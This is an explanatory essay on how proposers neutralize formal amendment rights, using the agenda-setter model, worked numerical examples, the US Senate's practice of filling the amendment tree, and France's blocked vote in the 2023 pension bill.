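# How proposers neutralize formal amendment rights, and how to tell whether a right to amend is real

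## Amendment rights and the take-it-or-leave-it choice

An amendment right is a formal right to change a proposal before deciding on it. Members of most legislatures have one, as do many committees and party conferences. The people who hold this right are called approvers, because a proposal needs their acceptance to take effect. The proposer, such as a government with its budget or a majority party leader with a bill, drafts the text and controls how it comes up for decision. If the approvers reject the proposal, a fallback applies, often the status quo.

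Without the right to amend, approvers face a take-it-or-leave-it choice between the proposer's exact text and the fallback. An amendment gives them a third option. Proposers have good reason to dislike that, but repealing the right is conspicuous and usually difficult. Some have instead used procedures that restore the take-it-or-leave-it choice while leaving the right formally in place. How much they gain depends on the fallback.

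### The agenda-setter model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) gave the standard account of a proposer's power. It dealt with local referendums on public spending, especially school budgets. Economists had usually assumed that such votes end at the level preferred by the median voter, the voter with as many people wanting more spending as wanting less. They reasoned that any other proposal would lose to a rival closer to what the median voter wants. Romer and Rosenthal observed that in many places nobody can make a rival proposal. A school superintendent or highway department writes one budget, the voters accept or reject it, and the law fixes what happens if they reject it. The median voter cannot hold out for a better figure, because no one will put it to a vote.

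In their model, every voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that ideal in either direction (economists call such preferences single-peaked). A voter approves any proposal at least as good as the fallback. The proposer, called the agenda setter, knows these preferences and wants the largest budget it can get. With *n* voters, it must find the highest spending level that at least *n*/2 of them will approve.

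If the fallback already gives the median voter at least as much spending as that voter wants, no larger budget can win, and the setter does best to leave the fallback in place. If the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the approved budget and can increase it, because the threat of a worse fallback helps the setter win approval for more spending.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrated this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved. If it is bad enough, voters will approve a replacement so expensive that all of them would have preferred a cheaper one. Romer and Rosenthal applied the same logic to the budget reformers of the 1970s, who wanted agencies to justify their spending from zero every few years. They concluded that where legislators would never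 let a programme lapse, a fallback of zero strengthens the agency's bargaining position, and a fallback above zero would hold spending down better.

The 1978 article was theoretical, but it proposed a test. In Oregon, a school district's fallback budget depended on a figure from 1916, which the law raised by 6 per cent a year. If voters could choose among competing budgets, that figure should not affect spending. If the model is right, districts with a small 1916 figure should spend more, other things being equal, because their voters face a worse fallback.

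### A worked example

Let policy be a number from 0 to 100, such as the level of a tax or the size of a programme. The fallback is 20, and the proposer wants 90. The deciding approver, the member whose vote makes the majority, wants 50 and dislikes a policy above 50 as much as one the same distance below it.

Suppose first that the approver can only accept or refuse. The fallback is 30 points from what it wants, so it accepts anything no more than 30 points away, which means any proposal from 20 to 80. The proposer picks 80. (At exactly 80 the approver is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. If ties went the other way the proposer would ask for 79, and nothing of interest would change.)

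Now suppose any member can amend the bill. The proposer brings 80, and a member moves to replace it with 50. The motion passes with the votes of the deciding approver and everyone who wants less than 50. No later amendment can pass, because the deciding approver would vote against any change from 50, joined by everyone who wants less if the motion is for 60, or everyone who wants more if it is for 40. The proposer still has reason to bring the bill, since the final result of 50 is closer to 90 than 20 is.

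So the amendment right is worth 30 points to the approver, the distance from 80 to 50. At 80 the approver is exactly as badly off as at 20, because each lies 30 points from its ideal. It therefore gains nothing by voting for the new law, while the proposer goes from 70 points away from its own ideal to 10.

The worth of the right changes with the fallback:

| Fallback | Highest text the approver accepts | Result without amendments | Worth of the right to the approver |
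|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

With a fallback of 0, the approver would accept 100, but the proposer wants only 90 and asks for that. In the last row, the right to amend is worth nothing for a different reason. The approver can amend a proposal but can't introduce one, so a proposer who foresees an amendment down to 50 makes no proposal and keeps 60.

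### What the model assumes

In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) conceded that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Three of its assumptions matter most for the worked example: policy lies on a single line, the proposer knows what the approver wants, and refusal has no downside for the approver except having to live with the fallback. The model also has only one vote, which is final.

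A proposer tends to do better when policy covers several issues, rather than a single line, and there is more than one vote. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the proposer makes one proposal after another, fitting each to whatever the previous vote left in force. Voters look ahead, and the proposer cannot promise anything about later proposals. The proposer still gets its favourite outcome from any initial fallback, provided preferences meet a condition that holds when policy has many aspects to trade against one another. On the single line of the example, a second proposal gains nothing, because once 80 is in force the approver refuses anything higher. With several issues, 80 may understate what a proposer can get.

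Uncertainty can hurt either side, depending on who is uncertain. Suppose the proposer does not know whether the approver wants 50, and so accepts up to 80, or wants 40, and so accepts up to 60. A proposal of 60 is sure to pass and gains 40 points over the fallback. A proposal of 80 gains 60 points if it passes, but at even odds that averages only 30, so the proposer asks for 60. It should propose 80 only if it thinks the approver is at least two-thirds likely to want 50. This example applies the rule for a single offer in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024). The same analysis shows that a proposer who can make another offer after a refusal may do even worse. An approver who wants 50 refuses 80 because it knows 60 will follow, so the proposer ends at 60 whichever approver it faces. Keeping preferences private therefore gives an approver some protection, but not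 reliably.

The protection disappears when the approver is the uncertain party. Lupia (1992) studied referendums in which voters do not know exactly what a proposal would do. He found conditions under which any such uncertainty, combined with a monopoly over proposals, leaves voters choosing between the status quo and the setter's favourite policy. The setter has no reason to moderate a proposal if voters cannot see the moderation. In the example, it would propose 90 instead of 80. Romer and Rosenthal had already studied uncertain turnout and a series of elections in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979).

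Strategic voting, in which approvers support one motion now in order to defeat another later, protects them less than much of the theory suggested. In that theory, a setter has near-dictatorial power over people who vote naively and considerably less over people who vote strategically. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a 1987 article in the *American Political Science Review*, pointed out that this comparison covered only one special type of agenda, and that the agendas of Congress often do not fit it. When every type that common parliamentary practice permits is included, the agenda has more influence over the outcome, even if everyone votes strategically.

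### Neutralizing devices

A neutralizing device is a procedure that leaves the amendment right in the rules but moves the outcome part or all of the way back to 80. If members can still move the text from 80 to 65 but no further, the device has removed half of the right's value.

This differs from a closed rule, such as those under which the US House of Representatives considers many bills without floor amendments. A closed rule leaves no amendment right to neutralize. The outcome may be the same 80, but anyone who reads the rule can see what it does, and members asked to accept it know what they are giving up and can ask for something in return. A neutralizing device is harder to spot. Someone who compared a rulebook with no right to amend and one with both a right and a neutralizing device would predict 80 from the first and, wrongly, 50 from the second.

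A failed amendment does not always mean that the proposer used a device to neutralize the right to amend. If a member who wants 30 moves to cut the text from 50 to 30 and loses, the right has still worked, because it entitles members to put an alternative to their colleagues, who may reject it. The right is real if the alternative that the deciding approver prefers can reach a vote and then become law.

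### Two legislatures

The best-known devices come from the US Senate and the French parliament, and a reader needs a little of the vocabulary of each.

The US Senate has 100 members. The majority party chooses a majority leader, who largely decides which bills the Senate considers and when. The majority leader is therefore the proposer in most of what follows, and the other senators are the approvers. The fallback for an ordinary bill is existing law. Lee (2026) reports in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* that Democratic senators settled on Chuck Schumer as the next majority leader on 1 December 2026.

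A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but senators may prolong debate to block it, a tactic called the filibuster. To limit debate, the Senate must vote for cloture, which for legislation normally takes 60 senators. One party rarely has that many. Republicans held 53 seats in July 2026, as Phillips (2026) noted in *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate*, so they needed at least seven votes from outside the party to advance most bills. In the terms of the example, the deciding approver on cloture is the sixtieth most willing senator, who may want something quite different from the median senator. The threshold is set by a Senate rule, not by the Constitution or statute, so senators can change it without the House or the president, as Williams (2026) explains in *The Senate Filibuster Is a Rule, Not a Federal Law*.

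The Senate also does much of its business by unanimous consent. A senator asks to do something that the rules would otherwise forbid or allow only slowly, and it happens unless a colleague objects. Any single opponent can therefore deny a right that depends on unanimous consent.

In France, "the government" means the prime minister and the other ministers. It proposes most important laws, including the budget. Parliament has two chambers: the National Assembly, which voters elect directly, and the Senate, which is elected mostly by local and regional officeholders. Both chambers debate and amend bills, but only the Assembly can force the government to resign.

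That last power shaped the present constitution, which founded the Fifth Republic in 1958. Cabinets under the Fourth Republic had fallen very often, and the framers wanted governments that would last. Huber (1996), in *Institutional arrangements, political parties, and parliamentary democracy*, recounts that Michel Debré, the constitution's chief architect, hoped to achieve this through the electoral law. He favoured single-member districts in which the candidate with the most votes wins, expecting them to produce solid one-party majorities. General de Gaulle feared that writing any electoral law into the constitution might lead voters to reject it in the referendum. The framers instead gave the government procedural tools to control what the chambers could do to its bills.

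Two of those tools matter here, the blocked vote and Article 49.3. The blocked vote, known in English-language studies as the package vote, is a single vote on all or part of a text with only the amendments that the government proposed or accepted. Article 49.3 lets a bill pass the Assembly without a vote unless the deputies bring down the government. Huber notes that both let a member of the government make the final take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and that critics call them antidemocratic because they effectively eliminate the deputies' powers of amendment. Both are neutralizing devices in the sense given above because deputies still hold those powers under the constitution.

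Both are still relevant. RTL's *Budget 2027* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Assembly, where the government had no majority, rejected the 2027 budget at first reading, and the bill went to the Senate in the government's original version. On 2 December, Public Sénat's *Budget 2027* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu was ready to use Article 49.3 for both the state and social security budgets.

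### Four checks

An amendment has to get through several stages before it changes anything, and a proposer can stop it at any of them. The four checks below follow an amendment through these stages. All four keep the worked example's single line and known preferences, but the check on refusal drops the assumption that saying no has no downside, and the check on survival drops the assumption that the approvers' vote is final.

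1. Can anyone other than the proposer offer amendments? If not, nobody can put 50 before the chamber, and members choose between 80 and 20.
2. Who picks the amendments that come to a vote? Members may be free to offer 50 and still never get to vote on it.
3. What does refusal cost? Approvers who pay a price for saying no, over and above the fallback, will accept texts they would otherwise turn down.
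4. Do adopted amendments survive to the final text? A proposer with the last offer, the power to put forward the final version after everyone else has finished amending, can let the chamber vote for 50 and then ask it to take or leave 80.

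## Check whether others can offer amendments: the Senate's amendment tree

US senators have a very broad formal right to amend bills. Any senator may propose an amendment on the floor, and in most cases it need not concern the bill's subject. But the Senate limits how many amendments can be pending (offered but not yet decided) at one time. If the majority leader fills all the available places with amendments, nobody else can offer one, and senators must choose between the leader's text and existing law.

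### The tree

A first-degree amendment would change the bill. While it is pending, a senator may propose a second-degree amendment, which would change that amendment. The Senate does not allow a third degree. Its precedents set out the permitted combinations in four charts, which senators call trees because the amendments look like limbs growing from the bill as a trunk (Davis, *Filling the Senate "Amendment Tree"*, 2015). Which chart applies depends on whether the first amendment inserts text, strikes text, strikes text and inserts something else, or substitutes a new text for the old one. Filling the tree takes between three and 11 amendments, depending on the chart, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filling the Amendment Tree in the Senate* (2015).

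Wallner argues in *Historical development of the Senate's amendment process* that the limits developed to help the Senate handle amendments in an orderly way. Senators should be able to improve proposed text before they vote on adding it to the bill, so some amendments have to wait while the Senate settles others.

The order in which senators offer amendments matters because a pending amendment can block others that rank below it. *The Basic Amendment Tree, Senate Version* (2019), a teaching page, quotes the rules for ranking them. A second-degree amendment ranks above a first-degree one, an insertion above a plain deletion, and a change to part of a text above a substitute for it. Anyone who wants to fill every place on the tree must therefore start with the lowest rank and work up, because starting higher closes some lower places before they are filled.

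### How a leader fills it

To fill the tree, the majority leader first needs to get the floor repeatedly. Under a Senate rule, the presiding officer must call on whoever speaks first. But when several senators seek the floor together, presiding officers since at least the late 1930s have called on the majority leader first, then on the minority leader and the two senators managing the bill, a practice known as priority of recognition. In principle any senator could fill the tree, but only the majority leader can count on getting the floor enough times to do it.

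The leader then has to amend their own amendments, which the Senate normally forbids. As Davis explains, a senator may withdraw or rewrite their own pending amendment at will, but needs unanimous consent to offer an amendment to it. Once the Senate has taken some action on the amendment, the sponsor can no longer withdraw or rewrite it alone, but can offer an amendment to it. The easiest action is to order the yeas and nays, a recorded vote that a fifth of the senators present can demand. So the leader offers an amendment, asks for the yeas and nays, gets the floor again and offers a second amendment to the first one.

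Even when the tree is full, a senator may move to commit the bill (send it back to a committee) and may attach instructions to report it back with a particular change. Those instructions can be amended in two degrees. A leader who wants to close every route also makes this motion and fills the places for amendments to it in the same way.

Finally, the leader files for cloture. If the Senate agrees, at most 30 more hours of consideration remain, and any new amendment must be germane, which roughly means confined to the bill's subject. If the tree stays full until cloture, nobody can offer a non-germane amendment before the rules forbid it. If the tree stays full through the 30 hours as well, nobody can offer a germane one either.

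Until then, the leader cannot reach a final vote either. The Senate must first deal with the pending amendments, and for most bills only cloture or unanimous consent limits debate on them. Madonna and Kosar (2015) point out in *Could the Modern Senate Manage an Open-Amendment Process?* that a leader who has filled the tree still needs enough support for cloture to reach a final vote.

The worked example, now with 100 senators and a majority party holding 51 seats, shows what each side loses from this. In the majority party, 45 senators want 80 or more, and six, including the deciding approver, want 50. In the minority, nine want 45 and 40 want 20 or less. The fallback is 20. With open amendments, the 49 minority senators and the six moderates would bring the bill down to 50, as before.

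Now the leader fills the tree. A bill at 80 would fail, because cloture needs the nine senators who want 45, and they accept nothing above 70. The leader therefore brings a bill at 70 and gets 60 votes. The cloture threshold has moved the bill ten points in the approvers' favor, but the amendment right has had no effect, since the bill would also have ended at 70 without it.

### The unemployment insurance bill of 2014

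Emergency benefits for about 1.3 million long-term unemployed Americans lapsed at the end of 2013. A bill, S. 1845, would have restored them for three months. The Senate voted 60 to 37 to open debate on 7 January 2014, according to ProPublica's *S.1845*. Six Republicans voted in favor, and several of them said afterwards that they had expected a chance to offer amendments.

Two days later the majority leader, Harry Reid, filled the tree. The official transcript, in the Congressional Record's *Emergency Unemployment Compensation Extension Act* (2014), gives his moves in order:

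| Reid's move | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Amendment 2631, offered for Senator Jack Reed | Extend benefits to mid-November, with savings to pay for them |
| Amendment 2632, to amendment 2631 | Make the act effective 1 day after enactment |
| Motion to commit the bill to the Finance Committee, with amendment 2633 as the instructions | Make the act effective 3 days after enactment |
| Amendment 2634, to the instructions | Change "3 days" to "4 days" |
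| Amendment 2635, to amendment 2634 | Change "4 days" to "5 days" |

He obtained the yeas and nays on amendment 2631, the motion to commit and amendment 2634, each time before adding the next layer. He also filed for cloture on amendment 2631 and on the bill. Only the first amendment contained any policy; the other four changed the effective date, and nobody could have wanted all four changes. Two amendments were enough to block further amendments to the bill itself, although the smallest chart has three places. This was presumably because the second amendment blocked any that ranked below it.

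Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican who had voted to open the debate, tried to get the floor first. Reid had started a quorum call, a roll call that suspends business and usually ends by unanimous consent. Portman asked twice to end it, and Reid objected both times. When Reid asked to end it, nobody objected, and he began offering his amendments. Portman later told the Senate that the result was a "take-it-or-leave-it proposal".

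John Cornyn, another Republican, counted 24 amendments his party had on file. Mitch McConnell, then the minority leader, asked Reid whether he would allow votes on any of them. Reid, who said he was responding to years of obstruction, answered no. Two Republicans who had voted to open the debate, Dan Coats and Kelly Ayotte, then each asked for unanimous consent to call up an amendment. Reid objected to the first request and Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, to the second.

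On 14 January the Senate refused cloture on amendment 2631 by 52 to 48 (LegiScan, *US SB1845*) and on the bill by 55 to 45. Both motions had a majority but not the 60 votes they needed. In February Reid wanted to replace the long extension with a three-month one, but he could no longer withdraw amendment 2631 on his own because the Senate had ordered the yeas and nays on it. The Congressional Record for 4 February shows that he asked for consent and that McConnell asked in return for the two parties to take turns offering amendments. Each objected to the other's request. Reid then moved to table the amendment, that is, to kill it without further debate, and the Senate agreed by 98 to 0. He filled the tree again, this time with amendments setting effective dates of 7, 8, 9 and 10 days. Cloture on the bill failed two days later, 55 to 43, and the bill went no further.

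So Reid could stop his opponents from amending the bill but could not make them accept it. It is harder to know whether their amendments would have passed, because the Senate never voted on them. McConnell said Reid feared that some would. The best evidence comes from the previous year's budget resolution, a type of measure on which leaders cannot use this device to block amendments. In the Congressional Record for 13 January, Senator Charles Grassley recalled that a Republican amendment to that resolution against a tax on medical devices had passed by 79 to 20, and one for the Keystone XL oil pipeline by 62 to 37. Senators risked little by voting for those amendments, because a budget resolution does not become law. The margins still suggest that leaders were keeping some proposals with majority support off other bills.

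### Open places that lead nowhere

Filling every place is conspicuous, and it angers senators whose consent the leader may need later. Wallner, in *The Senate Amendment Process*, describes a subtler method, the blocker amendment, which closes the places that matter and leaves the others open. (Senators also use the phrase for any amendment without content, as Cornyn did for one of Reid's date changes.)

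Wallner's example uses the tree for a bill to which someone has offered a complete substitute. One side has places for amending the original bill, and the other has places for amending the substitute, which is the text the leader wants to pass. The leader moves first and offers an amendment that inserts text into the substitute. This closes two other places on that side, and nobody can then amend the substitute directly without unanimous consent.

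Three places for amendments remain open. One is for changing the blocker amendment itself. If a senator offers an unwelcome change there, the leader can move to table the blocker to avoid a vote on that change. The other two are for amending the original bill. Senators can win votes there, but the substitute replaces the whole original text, including their changes, when the Senate adopts it.

Suppose the original bill and the substitute both set policy at 70. A senator moves to change the original to 50 and wins by 55 to 45. The Senate then adopts the substitute, which replaces the amended text, so policy is 70. If this number were the only issue, the 55 senators could save their amendment by voting the substitute down. If the substitute also contains other things they want, voting it down is harder because they would lose those too. The original bill may also be unrelated to the real proposal.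 In 2026 the Senate debated the SAVE America Act, which concerns proof of citizenship for voters, on a bill whose title was about an advisory committee for veterans.

### Amendments that need 60 votes

When every further amendment requires unanimous consent, the leader can set conditions for consenting. A common condition is that the amendment must get 60 votes rather than the usual simple majority. If it gets fewer, its sponsor withdraws it.

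Suppose the leader offers the same 100 senators an agreement on a bill set at 80. They may vote on an amendment to lower it to 50, but the amendment needs 60 votes to pass, while the bill needs only 51. All 49 minority senators and the six moderates vote for the amendment, but it fails because their 55 votes are a majority short of 60. A smaller cut would also fail, because the other 45 senators want 80 or more and oppose any reduction. On the final vote, those 45 and the six moderates prefer 80 to the fallback or are indifferent, so the bill passes by 51 to 49.

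That is ten points worse for the deciding approver than the 70 produced by a filled tree followed by cloture. The agreement kept the 60-vote threshold for amendments but removed it for the bill. Reid's final offer on S. 1845 had the same structure. He told the Senate he had offered up to 20 amendments, ten from each side. McConnell replied that every amendment would have needed 60 votes and final passage only 51 (Congressional Record, 15 January 2014), and Republicans refused. If the agreement had required 60 votes for both, the leader would have had to start from 70, but the amendment to 50 would still have failed with 55 votes.

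Senators accept such terms because the alternative may be no vote at all. A recorded vote lets them show constituents where they stand, even on an amendment that is bound to lose. Wallner adds that members who want to change a bill, or oppose it, can get this vote without the effort of a filibuster. Senators now routinely bargain over the threshold. During the same week in 2014, Senator Mary Landrieu offered opponents of a flood insurance bill a threshold of either 51 or 60 votes, for amendments and for passage, because her coalition could reach both.

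Legislative Procedure's *How Filling the Amendment Tree Closed the Senate Floor* dates the first documented agreement of this kind to the Congress of 1991–92. Such agreements were fairly uncommon until the Congresses of 2005 to 2008, when Bill Frist and then Reid used them more often, and they are now routine.

### How often leaders have done it

There is no standard count of how often majority leaders have filled the tree. According to a 2008 floor speech in the Congressional Record, George Mitchell, Trent Lott and Bill Frist each filled it nine times in their busiest two-year Congress, and Harry Reid had already passed them. Roll Call's *Small Pack of GOP Senators Dominated Amendments* (2011) reports Mitch McConnell's charge that Reid had done it 43 times. An article in the National Law Review later put Reid's count above 85, more than twice the combined total of all earlier leaders.

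| Leader | Count | Period | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Mitchell | 9 | 1993–94 | 2008 floor speech |
| Trent Lott | 9 | 1999–2000 | 2008 floor speech |
| Bill Frist | 9 | 2005–06 | 2008 floor speech |
| Harry Reid | 43 | to January 2011 | McConnell's charge |
| Harry Reid | 41 | to October 2011 | Research memo, including partly filled trees |
| Harry Reid | over 85 | to 2014 | National Law Review |

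Reid cannot have filled fewer trees by October 2011 than by January, so the two counts must use different definitions. The Congressional Research Service notes that there are different ways of counting. A partly filled tree may or may not be included, and S. 1845 counts once if the unit is the bill but twice if it is each time Reid filled the tree. The periods also differ, since the first three rows each cover a single Congress, while Reid's cover his whole time as leader up to the date given. Even so, no plausible change of definition would eliminate the gap between Reid and his predecessors.

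Accounts also differ on when the practice began. The National Law Review dates it to the mid-1980s, whereas Wallner writes that leaders did not use it before 1991. Madonna and Kosar report that most accounts credit Robert Byrd, who was majority leader from 1977 to 1981 and from 1987 to 1989. Byrd said in 1999 that he might have been the first, and that he had done it on "only a very few occasions". If those occasions count, the practice began before 1991. The 1991 date makes more sense if it refers to filling the tree regularly to shut out other senators' amendments. A tree can also fill up because many senators have offered amendments, so people can disagree about which early cases were deliberate.

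McConnell continued the practice after he succeeded Reid as majority leader in 2015, even though Republicans had campaigned against it in 2014 and he had promised a return to open amendments. He filled the tree on a homeland security funding bill that March. Brookings' *New report on Senate procedures show increased use, need for strategy* describes him doing it on three more measures later in the year, with amendments that made changes as small as moving the effective date by a day.

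John Thune, majority leader since January 2025, has continued the practice. In March 2026 he let the Senate debate the SAVE America Act at length but kept the tree full. According to Fox News' *SAVE America Act debate expected to plow through weekend*, this kept out Democratic amendments that would have changed the bill drastically and that Republicans knew they lacked the votes to defeat. This is unusually direct evidence that filling the tree changed an outcome, because Republicans expected to lose amendment votes even with 53 seats.

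congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) for 24 March lists three of Thune's amendments to the bill. He offered the first, an amendment to the first, and an amendment to the second, the same chain Reid had built on his motion to commit. Thune also chose an amendment that would get a vote. It came from a fellow Republican, Tommy Tuberville, and concerned transgender athletes in women's sports. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Thune filed for cloture on it on 19 March to set up a vote that Saturday. A full tree can therefore coexist with votes on amendments, provided they are ones the leader has chosen.

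### What other senators can do

The simplest countermove is to table one of the leader's amendments to free its place. A motion to table allows no debate and needs only a simple majority. Ayotte tried this on 9 January 2014. When she asked, the presiding officer confirmed that Reid's other amendments would still block hers even if she succeeded in tabling his motion to commit. She moved to table it anyway and lost by 42 to 54. A second attempt five days later failed by 45 to 55. Even if a senator cleared the whole tree, the leader, who has priority of recognition, could start filling it again.

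A majority could still stop the leader if it kept voting to reopen the tree. In the example, the 49 minority senators need only two of the six moderates to reach 51, and all six prefer 50 to the leader's text. The device works only because the moderates vote with their leader on procedure even though they prefer a different policy. They may do so out of loyalty, or because they fear that an open tree would let in other amendments, including some they would find embarrassing to vote on. On Ayotte's motion, Joe Manchin was the only Democrat to vote against Reid, and one Republican, Dean Heller, voted with Reid.

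A senator can also offer the forbidden amendment, wait for the presiding officer to rule it out of order, and appeal the ruling to the full Senate. Wallner and Kosar's *R Sheet on forcing votes* recommends doing this with a third-degree amendment. The Senate usually decides appeals by simple majority, so an appeal could in theory produce a vote closely tied to the amendment's subject. But the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate* (2013) explains that senators can usually debate an appeal and that a majority can table it, so the leader's side can block the appeal by prolonging debate or by voting to table. A successful appeal would also set a precedent for later bills, so majority members who want their leader to keep the device have another reason to resist.

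On 15 January 2014, Pat Toomey appealed a ruling that blocked his amendment to end unemployment benefits for people with incomes above $1 million a year, an idea that had won a vote of 100 to 0 in 2011. The Congressional Record shows that the presiding officer had ruled the amendment out of order because Reid's motion to take up the flood insurance bill was pending. The presiding officer said the appeal was debatable, Toomey asked for a quorum call, and the next senator to speak turned to flood insurance.

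Refusing consent or cloture has more force because it can stop the bill, but it doesn't get anyone an amendment, and the refusing senators may dislike what happens without the bill. In 2015 McConnell barred amendments to the USA Freedom Act, a surveillance law, and Rand Paul refused to allow an early cloture vote unless senators could offer some. As a result, parts of an earlier surveillance law lapsed for a day. In negotiation, threatening to refuse is more useful than refusing. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, noted on 14 January 2014 that his party had 55 seats, not 60, and told the Senate that the minority should get amendments in return for giving the majority a final vote (Congressional Record).

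Senators can also refuse to take up the bill, which leaves the leader no tree to fill. In June 2026 Thune had a chain of his own amendments ready for a bill on foreign intelligence surveillance. The Senate Press Gallery's *Thursday, June 4/Friday June 5, 2026* (2026) records that the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House's message on the bill, with seven Republicans among the opponents. The vote shows that a majority can stop the process at the start, but not that those senators objected to the tree.

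### How to recognize the failure

The first thing to check is the text in the occupied places. If the proposer would not mind losing it, it is probably there to keep others from using the place. Reid's four effective dates contradicted one another, and he later included them in a package that he asked the Senate to discard. One amendment with real content does not rule out blocking, since Reid's first amendment contained an entire benefits plan.

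The next thing to check is what a member must do to offer another amendment. If the member needs unanimous consent, the proposer can block the amendment by objecting. This is a more reliable sign than the content of the pending amendments, because an amendment offered to block others can contain serious policy and still fill the places that matter. The places can also fill up for a while when no one is trying to block amendments, but votes on the pending ones then free places for others. A proposer who is blocking amendments leaves the places occupied until cloture.

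If some places are open, tracing a successful amendment from one of them to the final text shows whether a substitute would erase it. It also helps to compare the number of votes an amendment needs with the number the bill needs. If an amendment needs 60 votes and the bill needs 51, a majority can prefer a policy of 50, vote for it and still get a policy of 80.

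## Check who picks the amendments put to the vote: France's blocked vote

Filling the tree stops senators from offering amendments at all. Under France's blocked vote, members of parliament can submit an amendment, defend it on the floor and hear the government's reply, but the government decides whether the text they vote on includes it.

### The rule

Article 44.3 of the French constitution lets the government demand a single vote on all or part of a bill, with only the amendments the government has proposed or accepted. The Sénat's *Projet de loi de financement rectificative de la sécurité sociale pour 2023* (2023) records Senator Éric Bocquet reading the article out during a debate on pensions on 10 March 2023.

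The rule applies in both chambers, and the government can use it without anyone's consent. When a minister requested a blocked vote in that debate, the presiding officer just took note of the request. The request can cover part of a bill, so the government can allow ordinary votes on the articles where it expects to win and request a blocked vote on the rest.

The presiding officer then explained that senators could still present their amendments, that the committee and the government would give an opinion on each, and that every political group could have one speaker for two minutes on each article. Senators lost the separate votes on amendments and articles, the short speeches that individuals may make before those votes, and the right to submit sub-amendments (amendments to amendments). In *Amendement n° CL330*, Molac and Lambert (2018) proposed abolishing the procedure, objecting that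 it forces a chamber to approve or reject the text as a block.

### The worked example under a blocked vote

The same 100 members as before, with a fallback of 20, now sit in a chamber where a simple majority is enough. Forty-five want 80 or more, six want 50, nine want 45 and 40 want 20 or less. The government introduces a bill at 90, its preferred level. Members submit two amendments, one to lower it to 80 and the other to 50. In an ordinary debate, the amendment to 50 would win by 55 to 45.

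The government asks for a blocked vote instead. If it keeps neither amendment, the bill fails, because the six moderates prefer 20 to 90. So the government accepts the amendment to 80 and leaves out the one to 50. The six are now indifferent between the bill and the fallback, so on the usual assumption they vote yes, and the bill passes by 51 to 49.

The text has come down ten points to 80, and the government can cite an amendment it accepted. But it would have had to offer 80 even if members had no right to amend, because they could still reject the bill. The six moderates do ten points worse than the 70 they got when a US majority leader filled the tree, because the French government does not need 60 votes.

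The debate may even help the government, because choosing its amendments after hearing the speeches gives it a better idea of how little it needs to concede. In the earlier example, a proposer who did not know whether the deciding approver wanted 40 or 50 played safe and asked for 60. If the government learns from the debate that the approver wants 50, it can ask for 80. Members who foresee this have a reason to sound harder to please than they are.

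### Several issues in one vote

A single vote also lets a popular clause carry an unpopular one. Suppose a bill has two clauses, and each member scores them against leaving the law unchanged:

| Members | Clause A | Clause B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +3 | +1 | +4 |
| 25 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| 35 | −4 | +1 | −3 |

In separate votes, clause A loses by 60 to 40 and clause B passes unanimously. In a single vote on both, the 25 members in the middle row vote yes, because they gain more from B than they lose from A, and the bill passes by 65 to 35. Those 25 get one point instead of the three they would have got from B alone.

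Two clauses can pass together even if a majority opposes each one. Suppose 30 members gain three points from clause A and lose one from clause B, another 30 gain three from B and lose one from A, and the remaining 40 lose one from each. Each clause would fail by 70 to 30 on its own, but together they would pass by 60 to 40.

Every final vote on a bill bundles its clauses in this way. In an ordinary debate, members can first vote to take out clause A, but under a blocked vote they can only propose taking it out, and the government can ignore the proposal. In the worked example, the government could even get its full 90 by adding a clause worth ten points to each of the six moderates, provided its other supporters did not mind.

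### The pension bill of 2023

The bill would raise the legal retirement age from 62 to 64. The government presented it as a bill amending that year's social security budget, which made it subject to strict deadlines. Under Article 47-1 of the *Constitution of October 4, 1958*, the National Assembly has 20 days for its first reading of such a bill and the Senate then has 15. The Assembly ran out of time, and the bill went to the Senate, where debate began on 2 March and had to end by midnight on Sunday 12 March.

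The parties of the right and centre had a majority in the Senate and mostly supported the reform. The left opposed it and submitted large numbers of amendments. The total was a record 8,903, according to Senate statistics.

On the morning of 10 March the committee in charge of the bill proposed amendment 2138, which kept early retirement at 60 for people with a permanent incapacity caused by their work. Olivier Dussopt, the labour minister, opposed it and put the cost at 250 to 260 million euros a year. Senators from left and right spoke in favour, and the Senate adopted it.

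Dussopt then asked for a break. When the sitting resumed 45 minutes later, he requested a single vote on Articles 9 to 20 and on the bill as a whole. Just under 1,000 amendments were pending. He read out a list of 60 to keep, including two sub-amendments, and excluded the rest unless they were identical to one on the list. The request did not affect the Senate's earlier decisions, so amendment 2138 stood.

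Most of the amendments he kept came from the committee and dealt with matters such as benefits for orphans and pension credits for volunteer firefighters. One Green amendment, on maternity leave taken before 2012, was included because it was identical to a centrist amendment that the minister had accepted.

Cross-party backing did not guarantee an amendment a vote, however. Annick Billon and other centrists proposed that a joint commission of employers and unions set the yearly budget of a new fund for preventing work-related wear and tear, subject to ministerial approval. The Socialists and the Greens submitted the same text. The proposal was not on the minister's list, so it could not come to a vote, and nobody can know whether it would have passed.

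Senators kept presenting amendments that had little chance of success. Jacques Fernique, a Green, introduced one by remarking that it was no longer quite an amendment, since it could not amend the law. The next day he presented another "in vain", but added that the minister could always change his mind. An amendment could now succeed only if the minister agreed to it, even if a majority of the Senate supported it.

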